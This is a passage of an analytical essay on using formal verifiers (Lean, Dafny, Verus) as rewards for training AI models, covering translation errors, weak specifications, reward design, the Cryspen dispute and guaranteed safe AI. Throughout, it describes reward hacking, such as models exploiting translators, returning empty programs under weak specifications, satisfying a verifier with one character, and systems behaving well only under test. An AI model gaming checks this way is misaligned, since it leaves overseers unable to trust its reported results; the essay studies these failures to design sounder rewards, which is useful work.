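Lean's verdicts did better than taking a single answer, but the process reward model did better still in every comparison. Combining the two did best. However, much of that advantage also appeared when two ordinary reward models were combined, and the combination with Lean beat that pair by only 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points, or two to about a dozen problems. Liu and colleagues think the two signals complement each other because the reward model predicts whether the solution will reach the right answer, while Lean checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones.

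*Draft-and-Prune* (2026) also works only at test time, on logic questions with a definite answer. It drafts several formal versions of a question independently, uses a solver to discard some of them, and combines the answers from the rest. This gives some protection against one bad translation, provided the drafts don't all make the same mistake.

### From choosing answers to training on them

When a checker only selects among finished answers, the only harm from its mistakes is some loss of accuracy. During training, the solver can also learn to exploit those mistakes, for example by phrasing doubtful steps so that the translator mistranslates them.

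Liu and colleagues say that their score could serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, but they leave this to future work, partly because of the computation required. Each step took an average of 1.02 translation attempts and 6.97 proof attempts, so a solution with ten such steps needs about 80 model calls. Scoring 8,192 solutions, as many attempts as DeepSeek-Prover-V2 made in one training iteration, would take about 650,000 calls before a single update. Limiting the prover to eight attempts would more than halve the total, and the prover would still prove over 80% of the claims.

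In *Theorem Prover as a Judge for Synthetic Data Generation*, Leang, Hong and colleagues (2025) did use Lean's verdicts on translated solutions for training. They generated new word problems and had two versions of GPT-4o solve each one. GPT-4o then translated the solutions into Lean and revised the code after errors, for up to five rounds, which raised the share of code that executed successfully from 60% to 87%. If Lean verified both solutions, the researchers used them as examples to imitate. If it verified only one, they used the pair for direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a model more likely to write the preferred answer than the rejected one. If it rejected both, they discarded the problem.

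They call this reinforcement learning from theorem prover feedback, but the models in training never submitted their own attempts to Lean, as provers do in their training loop. The solutions came from GPT-4o. Because the models couldn't discover what the checker would let through, the experiment provides little evidence about how well the reward resists gaming.

With only 3,508 training samples, most of the gains were small. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 82.4% to 83.8% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 44% to 46% on MATH-500. Mistral 7B lost about a point on each but gained 3.2 points on a harder variant of GSM8K. The much older Llama 2 7B had the largest gain, rising from 39% to 59% on simple arithmetic problems.

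A further test on GSM8K suggests that contrasting good solutions with bad ones helped more than removing the bad ones. Llama 3.1 scored 81.6% after imitating only the solutions that Lean had verified, slightly below its score without this training. Imitating every solution, including the rejected ones, gave 82.2%. Adding preference pairs, each with a good and a bad solution, to the verified examples gave 83.8%. The test did not include pairs chosen by another kind of judge, so some or all of this gain might have been possible without Lean.

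### When the translator repairs the mistake

A good mathematician translating a slightly wrong sentence into Lean will often write what the author must have meant. This helps with textbook theorems, but it defeats the purpose of checking a solver's reasoning. If the translator corrects a false step, Lean verifies the corrected version and the solver gets credit for the mistake.

Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, measured how often this happens. They took 12,784 steps from solutions that experts had marked as free of errors, and had GPT-5.2 change each one slightly to make it false. Three models judged 97.8% of the changes effective. Eight translators then translated both versions into Lean, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 tried to prove and to refute each translation. If the prover refutes the translation of a true step, the translator has introduced an error, and if it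 proves the translation of a false step, the translator has removed one. The method doesn't count a failure when the prover can't decide, so it tends to understate how often translators fail.

All four specialized translators often turned false steps into provable claims. Goedel's translator, which handled true steps best, did this most on the three hardest of the four datasets. The four general models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Plus, did it much less. Cornish and colleagues suspect this is a side effect of training, since developers fine-tune the specialized translators to produce correct Lean. Judging translators by how many of their statements a prover can prove, as StepFun's developers did, would also favour translators that do this.

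In one of their examples, the translator seems to have made a false step provable by accident rather than by correcting it. The original step assumed that 3ˣ = 5 and concluded with the number 45, presumably because 3ˣ⁺² is 9 × 5. The researchers changed 45 to 51. Kimina's translator had made x a real number in the original, but it made x a natural number in the altered version. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the altered claim was vacuously true and Lean could prove it. A search for contradictory hypotheses would catch this translation, but it would miss one that changed 51 back to 45.

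Cornish and colleagues also created errors with a simple program that changes numbers and signs. Goedel's share of provable translations then rose by another 9 to 11 points on the harder datasets. They say this is because a strong model can spot and repair such mechanical errors more easily. Part of the rise may also be because the program sometimes leaves a step true, as when it turns "17 is odd" into "13 is odd".

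A translator could pass their test by writing 0 = 0 for every valid step and 0 = 1 for every invalid one. The pipeline's verdicts would all be right, but the translator would have made every judgment instead of Lean. A real translator does the same thing to a lesser degree when it softens claims it classifies as doubtful. The repair rounds in Leang and colleagues' method add to this risk, since each revision is another chance to change the meaning of the step.

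They suggest training translators on false inputs so that the translators learn to preserve errors. Mechanical checks also help. In *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), numerical checks and checks for vacuous statements found translation errors that every model judge had missed, as well as mistakes in the source texts. But these checks work only for complete proofs or for theorems that a program can evaluate numerically. A vacuity check would not catch the reversed claim about √(x + 6) = x, because the equation has a solution at x = 3.

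### Steps that escape the check

Some steps make no claim that Lean could prove. Cornish and colleagues set aside 2,298 of 15,082 steps, about 15%, because they only introduced notation or assigned values. Mistakes in setting up a problem can therefore go unchecked. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount, and the model correctly concludes that the original price was $36. The Lean version assumes that the sale price is 0.4 times the original price. If the model had misread the discount and used 0.6, it would have got $24. A translator that copied the 0.6 would still have given Lean a true statement to prove, because 0.6 × 24 is 14.40.

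Other steps are hard to express in Lean. Only 873 of the 30,809 claims in Liu and colleagues' collection concerned geometry, and the prover proved 72% of them, compared with 82% in number theory. In a sample of 2,000 problems modelled on GSM8K, Leang and colleagues' pipeline rejected 30% while translating the question and failed to run about 5% of the rest, so it produced a verdict for only about two thirds of these grade-school problems. Some of the rejected questions were probably unclear, since a model had written them. Coverage would be much worse for research papers that use concepts missing from Mathlib.

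A trainer has no good way to score steps that the pipeline cannot check. Giving them no credit would push a model away from geometric arguments and toward algebra, regardless of which suits the problem better. Giving them full credit would leave their mistakes unpenalized. Liu and colleagues' prompt also lets the translator skip a non-numerical step that seems simple and intuitive, so a solver in training might learn to present its weakest step as obvious.

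### Graders that read the prose

The main alternative is to have a model read the whole argument and grade it. DeepSeek used this method to train DeepSeekMath-V2, released in late 2025. It trained a grader to find faults in written proofs and score them, with a second check on whether the faults were real. It then used the grader's scores to reward a model that writes proofs. The method needs no formal statement, so it covers any mathematics that the grader can follow.

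Leang and colleagues compared their Lean pipeline with a model grader, OpenAI's o1-mini, on 54 solutions that they had labelled by hand. The pipeline was right about 46 and o1-mini about 35. It is less clear what kinds of mistake they made. The published table implies different numbers of valid solutions for the two judges, although both judged the same 54. The totals agree if its rows and columns are swapped. In that case there were 37 valid solutions and 17 faulty ones, and the judges accepted the following:

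| Judge | Valid solutions accepted | Faulty solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Lean pipeline | 32 of 37 | 3 of 17 |
| o1-mini | 25 of 37 | 7 of 17 |

This favours Lean, but the sample is small and includes only solutions that the pipeline managed to run. Newer models would probably grade much better than o1-mini and translate better than GPT-4o. On MATH-500, however, the process reward model beat Lean's verdicts. Liu and colleagues also estimate that checking a step with Lean takes four to eight times as many model calls as using the process reward model.

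Model graders have a worse record when solvers are trained against them. Huang and colleagues trained a solver that learned to satisfy its verifier with a single character, and a long proof gives a solver more ways to persuade a grader. Persuasive wording has no effect on Lean's kernel, but the solver can still influence the verdict through the translator, which reads its prose just as a grader does. With the formal route, however, every verdict comes with a claim that a person can compare with the original sentence. An auditor can see that a translator has changed 51 to 45 much faster than they can work out why a grader gave a bad proof full marks.

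A model grader therefore seems the better main reward for training on prose, because it can grade every solution. Lean is more useful alongside it, for checking calculations and algebra and auditing a sample of the solutions the grader accepts.

### Does practice in Lean help ordinary reasoning?

A trainer could avoid translating prose if practice with formal proofs also made a model reason better in words. There is some evidence on how skills carry over from formal proofs to ordinary language and the reverse.

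General reasoning ability seems to help with translation more than with proving. In tests reported in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, Claude Opus 4.5 produced an acceptable translation for 92% of CombiBench's problems within eight attempts, while the best earlier specialized translator did so for 73%. Models judged which translations were acceptable, so both figures may be too high. Gemini 3 Pro proved only 56.2% of miniF2F's problems within 32 attempts, while the specialized Goedel-Prover-V2-32B proved 88.1%. The developers warn that unreliable access to the closed models may have affected their scores. Alpöge's work with Claude suggests that at least one general model has since become very good at writing Lean.

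In the other direction, Meituan compared its prover with LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601, a general model built from the same base.

| Benchmark | General model | Prover |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 99.6% | 97.7% |
| HMMT 2025 | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 78.6% | 77.3% |
| AMO-Bench, English | 61.6% | 62.2% |
| AMO-Bench, Chinese | 56.8% | 57.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 80.5% | 79.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 82.8% | 81.8% |
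| OJBench (programming) | 42.2% | 41.8% |

The prover did slightly worse on six benchmarks and slightly better on two, with an average loss of about 0.9 points. On AIME, which has 30 problems, the difference is little more than half a problem. The developers conclude that formal training reduces informal ability somewhat, but the comparison can't isolate its effect. They mixed a large amount of general data into the prover's training to preserve its other skills, so formal training alone might have reduced those skills more. The two models also differed in the rest of their later training, which could explain losses this small.

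These scores provide no evidence that formal practice makes a model better at ordinary problems. However, the benchmarks check only final answers and working programs, so they don't measure the rigour of a model's written proofs, where practice in Lean seems most likely to help.

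## Does the reward keep its strength for verified software?

Programmers already write software in formal languages, so nobody has to translate a program from prose before a machine can check it. But the description of what the program should do still starts out as prose, and someone has to turn it into a formal specification. The checker can establish only that the program meets that specification.

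### A sorting function

Suppose a function receives a list of integers a and should return the same integers in order as a list b. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, expresses this with two postconditions, which are conditions that the result must meet:

`ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]`

`ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)`

The `forall` line requires b to be sorted, and the `multiset` line requires b to be a permutation of a, since `multiset` counts how often each element occurs and ignores order.

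The code could be insertion sort, which takes the elements of `a` one at a time and puts each in its place in `b`. To prove it correct, someone has to supply a loop invariant, a condition that holds before the loop starts and after every pass. Here, the invariant is that after `i` passes, `b` is sorted and contains exactly the first `i` elements of `a`. This is true at the start, when `b` is empty, and each insertion preserves it. When `i` reaches the length of `a`, the invariant implies both postconditions. Dafny breaks the argument into small proof obligations and passes them to an SMT solver, an automatic prover for formulas that combine logic with arithmetic. Dafny usually produces no proof term for a second kernel to recheck, so its trusted base includes the solver.

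When a sorting program verifies, the proof covers lists of every length. But if the specification doesn't require the output to be a permutation of the input, the one-line program `b := [];` also verifies, because an empty list is sorted. This program receives the full reward without a loop or an invariant.

A precondition limits the inputs that the function has to handle, and a bad one does at least as much damage. No list has negative length, so every program verifies under `requires |a| < 0`, just as any conclusion follows from contradictory hypotheses in mathematics. A more likely mistake is to require distinct elements by writing that a[i] ≠ a[j] for all i and j, without excluding i = j. Only the empty list meets this condition, so `b := [];` satisfies both postconditions.

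### Specification, code and proof

If people supply the specification and the code, a checker can reward the proof exactly as it does in mathematics. If they supply only the specification, it can reward the code and the proof together. It can't reward a specification on its own, because a model that writes all three earns the most reward by writing a specification that requires nothing of the code.

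*Re:Form* (2025) trained models to write Dafny specifications for existing code, and one reward was for specifications consistent with the code. Even `ensures true` meets that condition, because it is consistent with any code. The researchers also used the verifier to compare the model's specification with a reference. A specification is at least as strong as the reference if it accepts every input that the reference accepts and promises at least as much about the output. Both conditions are implications that Dafny can try to prove, but someone has to write the reference first.

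VERINA, a benchmark of 189 programming problems in Lean, scores code, specifications and proofs separately. When it came out in 2025, the best model wrote correct code for 61% of the problems, good specifications for 51% and valid proofs for under 4%. CLEVER, another Lean benchmark, requires a proof that the model's specification is equivalent to a hidden one, and the models tested at its release solved at most one of its 161 problems from start to finish.

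In the vericoding benchmark, a model is given a specification and must write both the code and the proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) quotes the benchmark's results for Dafny, where Claude Opus 4.1 solved 67.5% of the tasks and 82.2% were solved by at least one of the tested models. The corresponding rates were about 44% for Verus, a verifier for Rust, and 27% for Lean. Dafny and Verus use a solver for routine proof steps, which probably explains part of the difference, though the tasks also differ.

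### Training against a fixed specification

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, report the strongest training results so far. Their models work over as many as 20 turns, reading the verifier's errors and revising. An audit rejects any submission that changes the specification or assumes a step instead of proving it. The reward has these parts:

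- a share between 0 and 1 for the proof obligations that the program meets, with more weight on the important kinds
- a bonus of 2 if everything verifies and the audit finds nothing wrong
- a penalty of 1 for changing the specification
- a penalty of 3 for assuming what the model had to prove

A complete proof therefore scores up to 3, and an honest partial attempt scores between 0 and 1. A changed specification scores at most 0, because the audit also withholds the bonus, and an assumed proof scores at most −2. Submitting nothing scores −1.5, which is better than an assumed proof but worse than an honest attempt.

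Like other dense rewards, the partial credit can favor a useless program over a nearly complete one. Suppose the reward for the sorting task counts only its two postconditions. A program that returns an empty list meets the ordering clause and scores 0.5. A real insertion sort with no loop invariant fails both clauses and scores 0, because the verifier can't prove anything about b after the loop. If no attempt in the group verifies, GRPO pushes the model toward the program that returns an empty list.

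In practice the dense reward still did much better than a binary one. The table shows the share of held-out DafnyBench problems that a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model solved after each kind of training. In annotation repair, the model receives correct code and writes only the proof.

| Training | Annotation repair | Code and proof |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Imitating reference proofs | 60.9% | 53.2% |
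| Binary reward | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Dense reward | 76.7% | 93.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, for comparison | 95.4% | 97.6% |

The dense reward added little for proofs alone, much like the tactic credit that other researchers tried in Lean. The large gain came when the model also had to write code. Ma and colleagues attribute this gain to groups in which every attempt fails, where only the dense reward can rank the attempts. That is plausible, but the untrained model already solved two thirds of the problems, so such groups may not have been very common. Each trained figure also comes from the checkpoint that did best on the held-out problems, which inflates all of the figures somewhat.

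The main model reached 88.7% on its own. It reached 93.5% when a second, frozen model, trained only on annotation repair, rewrote the proof of each submission.

Training in Dafny carried over to Verus. After training, the model could write both code and proof for 36.6% of Verus problems, up from 17.2%, although it had never trained on Verus or on Rust programs with proofs. When it had to write only the proof, its success rate rose less, from 9.5% to 13.1%.

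The Lean results in Tan's thesis come from better search with a fixed model, not from training. A program that splits a proof into subgoals and revises failed attempts solved 69.2% of a small vericoding sample, compared with 46.2% for direct repair. On VERINA, it solved 7 of 42 tasks that had remained unsolved.

### Rewards for empty programs

Tan's training experiments show the effect of weak fixed specifications. He trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 618 programming exercises from the vericoding benchmark. A verified Dafny program earned a reward of 1, one that only compiled earned 0.1, and one that changed the specification or switched off the verifier earned 0. On held-out exercises, the average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581, which means 53% to 58% of the programs verified.

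He then read the model's answers to five exercises that the training program had logged. One exercise, Cowbell Packing, had only one postcondition, `result >= 0`, and the model returned 0. In another, about the remaining area of a farm, the specification included a helper function that computed a·b − a − b + 1, and the model just called the helper.

Tan classes both answers as specification hacking, but returning 0 is useless, while calling the helper gives the correct area. The farm exercise was just too easy to teach the model anything. In Dafny, the exercise's author can easily fix this by marking the helper as `ghost`, which allows it in specifications and proofs but not in code that runs, so the model has to write the calculation itself.

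Five exercises are too few to tell how common such answers were. To clean the data, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the benchmark for faithfulness, leaked answers and difficulty, and kept 1,149. When the same kind of model trained on these tasks, its held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247, then fell to 0.097. The filter also removed easy tasks, so these scores don't show how much of the earlier score came from hacking.

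After training, the model with 30 billion parameters solved 31.1% of tasks within four attempts, up from 5.4% before training. The thesis presents this final result as an improvement from 9.7%, but that is a less fair comparison because 9.7% is the small model's average reward after one attempt. The larger model seems to have learned little about repair from the repeated attempts, since 87 of its 90 successes in the validation logs came on the first attempt.

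In a contest that began in July 2026, contestants had to write efficient zero-knowledge circuits, which are systems of equations that let someone prove they did a computation correctly without revealing its private inputs. zkSecurity's *zk.golf* explains that a proof of soundness alone would not have been enough. Soundness means that every computation the circuit accepts obeys the specification. The most efficient sound circuit is the equation 1 = 0, which no values satisfy, so it accepts nothing. Contestants therefore also had to prove completeness, which means that the circuit accepts every valid computation.

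According to *zksecurity launched a lean4 challenge to formally verify zk circuits*, a company called QED Audit still took over the leaderboard by making a premise false, so that the required implication held trivially. The organisers wrote the assumptions for each circuit, so it is unclear which premise a contestant could have controlled. The report is also short and second-hand, and its writer was unsure of the details, so it does not count as evidence that the contest failed.

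### Failures outside the proof

A specification can be sound and still cover only part of the software. lean-zip is a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data under one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. This theorem would also hold for a program that returned its input unchanged instead of compressing it. lean-zip has further proofs about the compression format, but a trainer who used only the round-trip theorem as a reward would also reward that shortcut.

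The theorem also covers only files that lean-zip compressed itself, while a real library has to open files from untrusted sources. According to kirancodes.me, the testing that exposed the overflow in Lean's runtime also crashed lean-zip's archive reader. The contents of a 156-byte ZIP file were listed as several exabytes, and the program tried to reserve that much memory. No proof had failed, because the archive reader had no theorems.

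Ma and colleagues found a similar gap in SWE-Proof, a benchmark based on real bug reports in Python projects. For each report, the model writes a small Python program that captures how the fix must behave, and proves it correct in the verifier Nagini. On this task alone, training raised the success rate from 56.3% to 100%, though the rates suggest a test set of only about 32 problems. The researchers then asked the model to repair the project as well. With a helper model rewriting the proofs, up to 88.1% of the small programs passed verification, but at most 72.5% of the repairs passed the project's hidden tests. The proof covers only the small program, which has no formal connection to the repair.

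### The dispute over Cryspen's libraries

Cryspen develops cryptographic libraries with formally verified parts. In February 2026, the consultancy Symbolic Software published five new vulnerabilities in these libraries. One was a message counter that could wrap around to zero, causing it to reuse a value that must never repeat.

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* quotes Cryspen's reply that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". Cryspen said one flaw was in a fallback for a processor instruction and another was in an unverified wrapper. It also accused Symbolic Software of acting in bad faith. Symbolic Software objects that Cryspen ignored four of six known vulnerabilities in its reply, and that it closed Symbolic Software's proposed fixes and later adopted them.

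Symbolic Software then looked at the verified part and reported three errors concerning ML-KEM, a US standard for exchanging encryption keys that is meant to withstand quantum computers.

The easiest error to follow is a rounding mistake. To decompress a d-bit number x, the standard multiplies it by 3329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds. A program can do this rounding by adding half the divisor before it divides, so it should add half of 2ᵈ here. Cryspen's specification instead added 1664, which is half of 3329 and belongs in the compression function. For d = 1 and x = 0, this gives 1664/2 = 832 instead of 0. Symbolic Software claims that the specification disagrees with the standard on every input for five values of d. That overstates the error, because for d = 11 the two agree on about 69% of inputs, including 0.

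Another error was a missing step in the encryption specification, so it added a transformed polynomial to untransformed ones. The third was a lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers fit in a single bit. All three went undetected because, by default, the build system accepted the relevant proofs without checking them. Cryspen's documentation nevertheless listed the modules as verified.

The two companies' claims conflict less than their tone suggests. Symbolic Software says that the running code was correct in both cases where the specification was wrong, and it describes no attack based on the false lemma. Cryspen's statement about its code may therefore still be true. But if Symbolic Software has read the build files correctly, Cryspen had no basis for calling these modules verified, because they had Lean-style admitted goals in place of proofs.

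The rounding mistake in the specification would do more harm in training than it did in Cryspen's library, where an engineer had written the correct function anyway. A model rewarded for meeting this specification would earn 0 for the correct function and 1 for the wrong one.

### Testing the specification

One remedy is to test the specification. A trainer can try it on a wrong output, such as an empty list as the sorted version of [2, 1], and discard the specification if it accepts that output. The trainer can also check that it accepts known correct answers.

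A specification can sometimes be proved complete, meaning that it allows only one output for each input. For sorting, the proof must show that two ordered lists with the same elements are equal. The proof fails without the permutation clause, because [] and [1] are both ordered and so would both be allowed as outputs for the same input. The table shows how these tests would do on the faults described above.

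| Fault | Try a wrong output | Try a known correct answer | Prove that only one output fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting without the permutation clause | caught | missed | caught |
| Precondition that no input meets | caught | missed | missed |
| Wrong rounding in ML-KEM | usually missed | caught | missed |
| No specification for the archive reader | nothing to test | nothing to test | nothing to test |

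The completeness proof doesn't catch the impossible precondition, because no input satisfies it, or the rounding error, because the faulty formula also gives exactly one output. The proof can also fail for good specifications. For example, a specification for sorting people by age can correctly allow two 30-year-olds to appear in either order.

Ordinary unit tests would catch many weak specifications. A program that always returns an empty list or 0 may satisfy a weak specification, but it would fail a simple test. A trainer could reward only programs that verify and also pass a few hidden tests. The proof would cover the inputs that the tests leave out.

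People still have to look for what is missing from a specification. zkSecurity argues that this is much easier than reviewing optimized code, because a specification can use the plainest form of a calculation. For example, the algorithm for checking an RSA signature takes a few lines, while the circuit for it is extremely complex. Yet Cryspen's chief research scientist wrote the faulty rounding formula, and it remained for about 18 months. Specifications also get longer and harder to review as software gets more realistic. The median specification has 16 lines in DafnyBench and 117 in SWE-Proof.

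A reviewer also has to list what the proofs assume. The Ethereum Foundation did this for the Lean proofs of SP1, a virtual machine for zero-knowledge proofs, and found four explicit axioms.

### Where the companies see the bottleneck

Several companies want to sell verification by AI, including &Truth, Axiom and Logical Intelligence, which Metz describes in the *New York Times*. Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor who helped found &Truth, argues that the methods behind recent mathematical proofs can also verify software. Experts need years to verify a large program by hand, and the companies hope to do it in hours or days.

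According to Metz, the difficulty comes at the start, when someone has to define how the application should behave before an AI can prove anything. Mathematics has had settled rules for centuries, while software is messier, and its designers can't foresee everything that users and attackers will do.

The training results support his account. Claude Opus 4.7 can already write the code and proof for nearly all of DafnyBench's textbook-sized programs. Larger systems will need much longer proofs, but a checker can reward progress on those. It can't reward a model for noticing that a program that reads archive files needs a theorem about oversized files. The models that Ma and Tan trained were given all their specifications.

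## Can formal rewards reach beyond mathematics and software?

Most kinds of work, unlike programming, don't start out in a language that a machine can check. Before a checker can reward proofs in a new field, the field has to supply:

- a formal language for its claims
- axioms that experts accept, or a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world
- a specification that captures what people want
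- proofs short enough for a model to find

If a field supplies all of these, the method extends fully, and a checker can score the whole task as it does in mathematics. In a partial extension, the checker scores only some of the task, such as the arithmetic in a tax return. A model might also transfer skills from formal training to fields that no checker covers, but the comparison of Meituan's prover with its general model showed no sign of this.

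| Field | Formal language | Axioms or model | Specification | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and protocols | yes | good for digital behaviour | often a published standard | long for complete designs |
| Physics and engineering derivations | yes, for the equations | approximations that hold within limits | clear if someone supplies the target | often short |
| Tax and contract law | for calculations and deadlines | the legal text, but not the facts of a case | partly open to interpretation | usually short |
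| Company policy | for rules about recorded facts | the company's records | often incomplete | usually short |
| Essays and advice | only for isolated claims | none | none | none for the task as a whole |

### Hardware, protocols and physics

Outside mathematics and software, formal rewards extend most fully to digital hardware and communication protocols. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann cites HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Its verified components, such as the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system), withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But the effort needed for proofs has grown steeply with system size. Chip designers usually verify small parts of a design and test the rest with random simulations.

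A proof about a chip also covers only a model of the chip. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that attackers have broken formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware. For example, reading one row of a memory chip repeatedly and rapidly can flip bits in neighbouring rows, which cannot happen in a model that assumes memory works perfectly.

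Physics has the same gap between model and world. An ideal gas obeys pV = nRT, where p is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas, R a constant and T the temperature. If n and T stay the same, then p₁V₁ = p₂V₂. Lean can prove this for every pressure and volume, but it cannot check whether the gas in a real cylinder is close enough to ideal for the law to apply.

Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, cites a chemical physics group's work in Lean in a comment on Dickson's sceptical essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). The group formalized two theories of how gas molecules stick to surfaces, and formalizing them required mathematical conditions that the original papers had not stated. Omohundro argues that known physics already describes everything in ordinary experience, and that engineers' models are based on it. Another commenter replied that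 engineers use separate approximations for optics, friction and semiconductors, often fitted to measurements, and that nobody has derived from fundamental theory alone how water freezes.

For a reward, who chooses the approximation matters more than whether a complete theory exists. If a physicist supplies the assumptions and the target equation, a trainer can reward the derivation as in mathematics. But a model that chose its own assumptions could assume the target equation.

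### Law and company policy

Some laws are close to calculations. Catala, a programming language for legislation developed in France, lets people write a statute and its code side by side. Writing the French rules on family benefits in Catala exposed a bug in the official implementation. Tax rules also suit this treatment, except where they require judgment, such as deciding whether a dinner was a business expense.

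*NeuroSTAR* (2026) presents a system that translates rules into temporal logic, which can express the order of events, as in "the car stays stopped until the light turns green". The system's accuracy was 96.4% and 100% on two strictly filtered benchmarks. Real driving law was harder, mainly because the vocabulary of basic facts used to build the formulas had gaps. The existing test material for this kind of translation is also poor. The developers removed 48% of the existing benchmark data after finding ambiguities and inconsistencies.

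*NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) trains a model to translate requirements into temporal logic, using a verifier's results as the reward. This reward is formal, but its usefulness depends on what the verifier compares the formula with. A formula can be consistent and still express the wrong requirement, which is also a risk when translating into Lean.

Contract review systems usually split the work between a language model and a formal evaluator. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) turns a company's negotiation policy into formal rules and applies them to non-disclosure agreements. A language model reads the contract and answers the factual questions that the rules depend on, such as how long a duty of secrecy lasts. If the model misreads a clause, the evaluator still applies the correct rule, but to an incorrect answer.

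Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a check of this kind for chatbots, called Automated Reasoning checks. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a customer uploads a document, and the service extracts formal rules and variables from it. A language model then translates the chatbot's answer into those variables, and the service uses formal logic to test it against the rules.

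In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS claims "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses. This figure is AWS's own and describes the best case. AWS also says in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer has defined the policy.

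In an example from the documentation, a student uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to hand in homework late. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the claim may count as valid. AWS's service only reports its findings, but if a trainer used them as a reward, a model could learn to base doubtful claims on facts the policy has no variables for.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much of a policy a formal check can cover. It uses policies written in Lean for simulated customer service tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms. The 45 rules cover what a program can enforce when an agent calls a tool, such as the requirement that an order belong to the customer. Compiled Lean code checks each action before it takes effect.

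The agents carried out at least 33 forbidden actions without the guard and none with it. Task success fell from 72.7% to 70.9% when the guard explained its refusals, which was not a significant change. A model acting as judge still found violations of the full written policy in 6.5% of the guarded conversations, compared with 9.7% of the unguarded ones. The judge makes mistakes, but some of the remaining violations probably concern duties that the Lean rules leave out.

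Proofs were not hard to find here. If an agent tries to spend 70 from a budget with only 40 left, Lean can search for a permitted amount, such as 40, and prove that the policy allows it. In a test on 252 refusals caused by a bad value, the search found an alternative it could prove was allowed for 88, in a median time of 2 milliseconds.

### A robot that must not hit anyone

A delivery robot's safety rule shows which parts of such a reward are proved. Suppose the robot drives down a corridor at v metres per second toward a person d metres away, who is walking toward it at w metres per second. The robot takes τ seconds to react to an order to brake, and then slows by b metres per second every second.

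The robot travels vτ + v²/(2b) metres before it stops, which takes τ + v/b seconds. In that time the person covers w(τ + v/b) metres. The robot therefore stops without a collision if

d > vτ + v²/(2b) + w(τ + v/b)

With v = 1, τ = 0.2, b = 2 and w = 1.5, the robot travels 0.45 metres and the person 1.05, so d must be more than 1.5 metres. A trainer could give a controller a reward of 1 only if a proof shows that the controller always orders braking before the distance falls to this limit.

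| Part of the reward | Status |
|---|---|
| Braking in time prevents a collision, at every speed | proved |
| The controller always orders braking in time | proved, if the code is simple enough to verify |
| The brakes slow the robot by at least 2 m/s every second | assumed |
| Nobody approaches faster than 1.5 m/s | assumed |
| The sensor never overstates the distance | assumed |
| "No collision while moving" is what people want | a human choice |

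Suppose the distance is 1.6 metres, but the floor is wet and the brakes work only half as well. The robot now needs 2.5 metres to stop, so it hits the person at about half a metre per second. The proof is still valid, but it no longer applies, because the assumption about the brakes is false.

The specification is also incomplete. A robot that never leaves its charging station satisfies it and earns the full reward, so the trainer has to require deliveries too. A robot that stops in front of a fire exit satisfies it as well.

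According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a robot that makes ten decisions a second with a model that is wrong at one step in a million, this bound is about 96.5% over an hour and 75% over eight hours. Optimizing a controller against the model can make errors more frequent, because training may steer the controller toward situations where the model is wrong. The bound ε must therefore cover those situations as well as the ones engineers had in mind.

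### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to apply this kind of argument to advanced AI in general, an approach they call guaranteed safe AI. It needs a world model, which predicts the effects of an AI system's outputs, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then shows that the system meets the specification within the model. For the robot, the world model consists of the equations of motion and the limits on braking and walking speed.

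The guarantee can be an upper bound on the probability of harm rather than an absolute assurance, and the world model can include uncertainty. The paper also ranks the possible versions of each component. Among world models, a simulator trained on data that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom, and a model that experts have fully audited ranks higher.

They mainly argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, since testers can miss a dangerous input and a deceptive system could behave well only during tests. They compare AI with civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They also point out that a specification for a whole system can be easier to write than one for its parts. For a self-driving car, a collision is much easier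 to define than correct object recognition, which is hard to specify.

The talk *Provably Safe AI* proposes a legal ban on artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded this work since 2024 through Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple launched. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could be useful in safety-critical fields if a "gatekeeper" verified its outputs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he dropped the plan to train specialised models because general models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon gain many of the necessary skills anyway.

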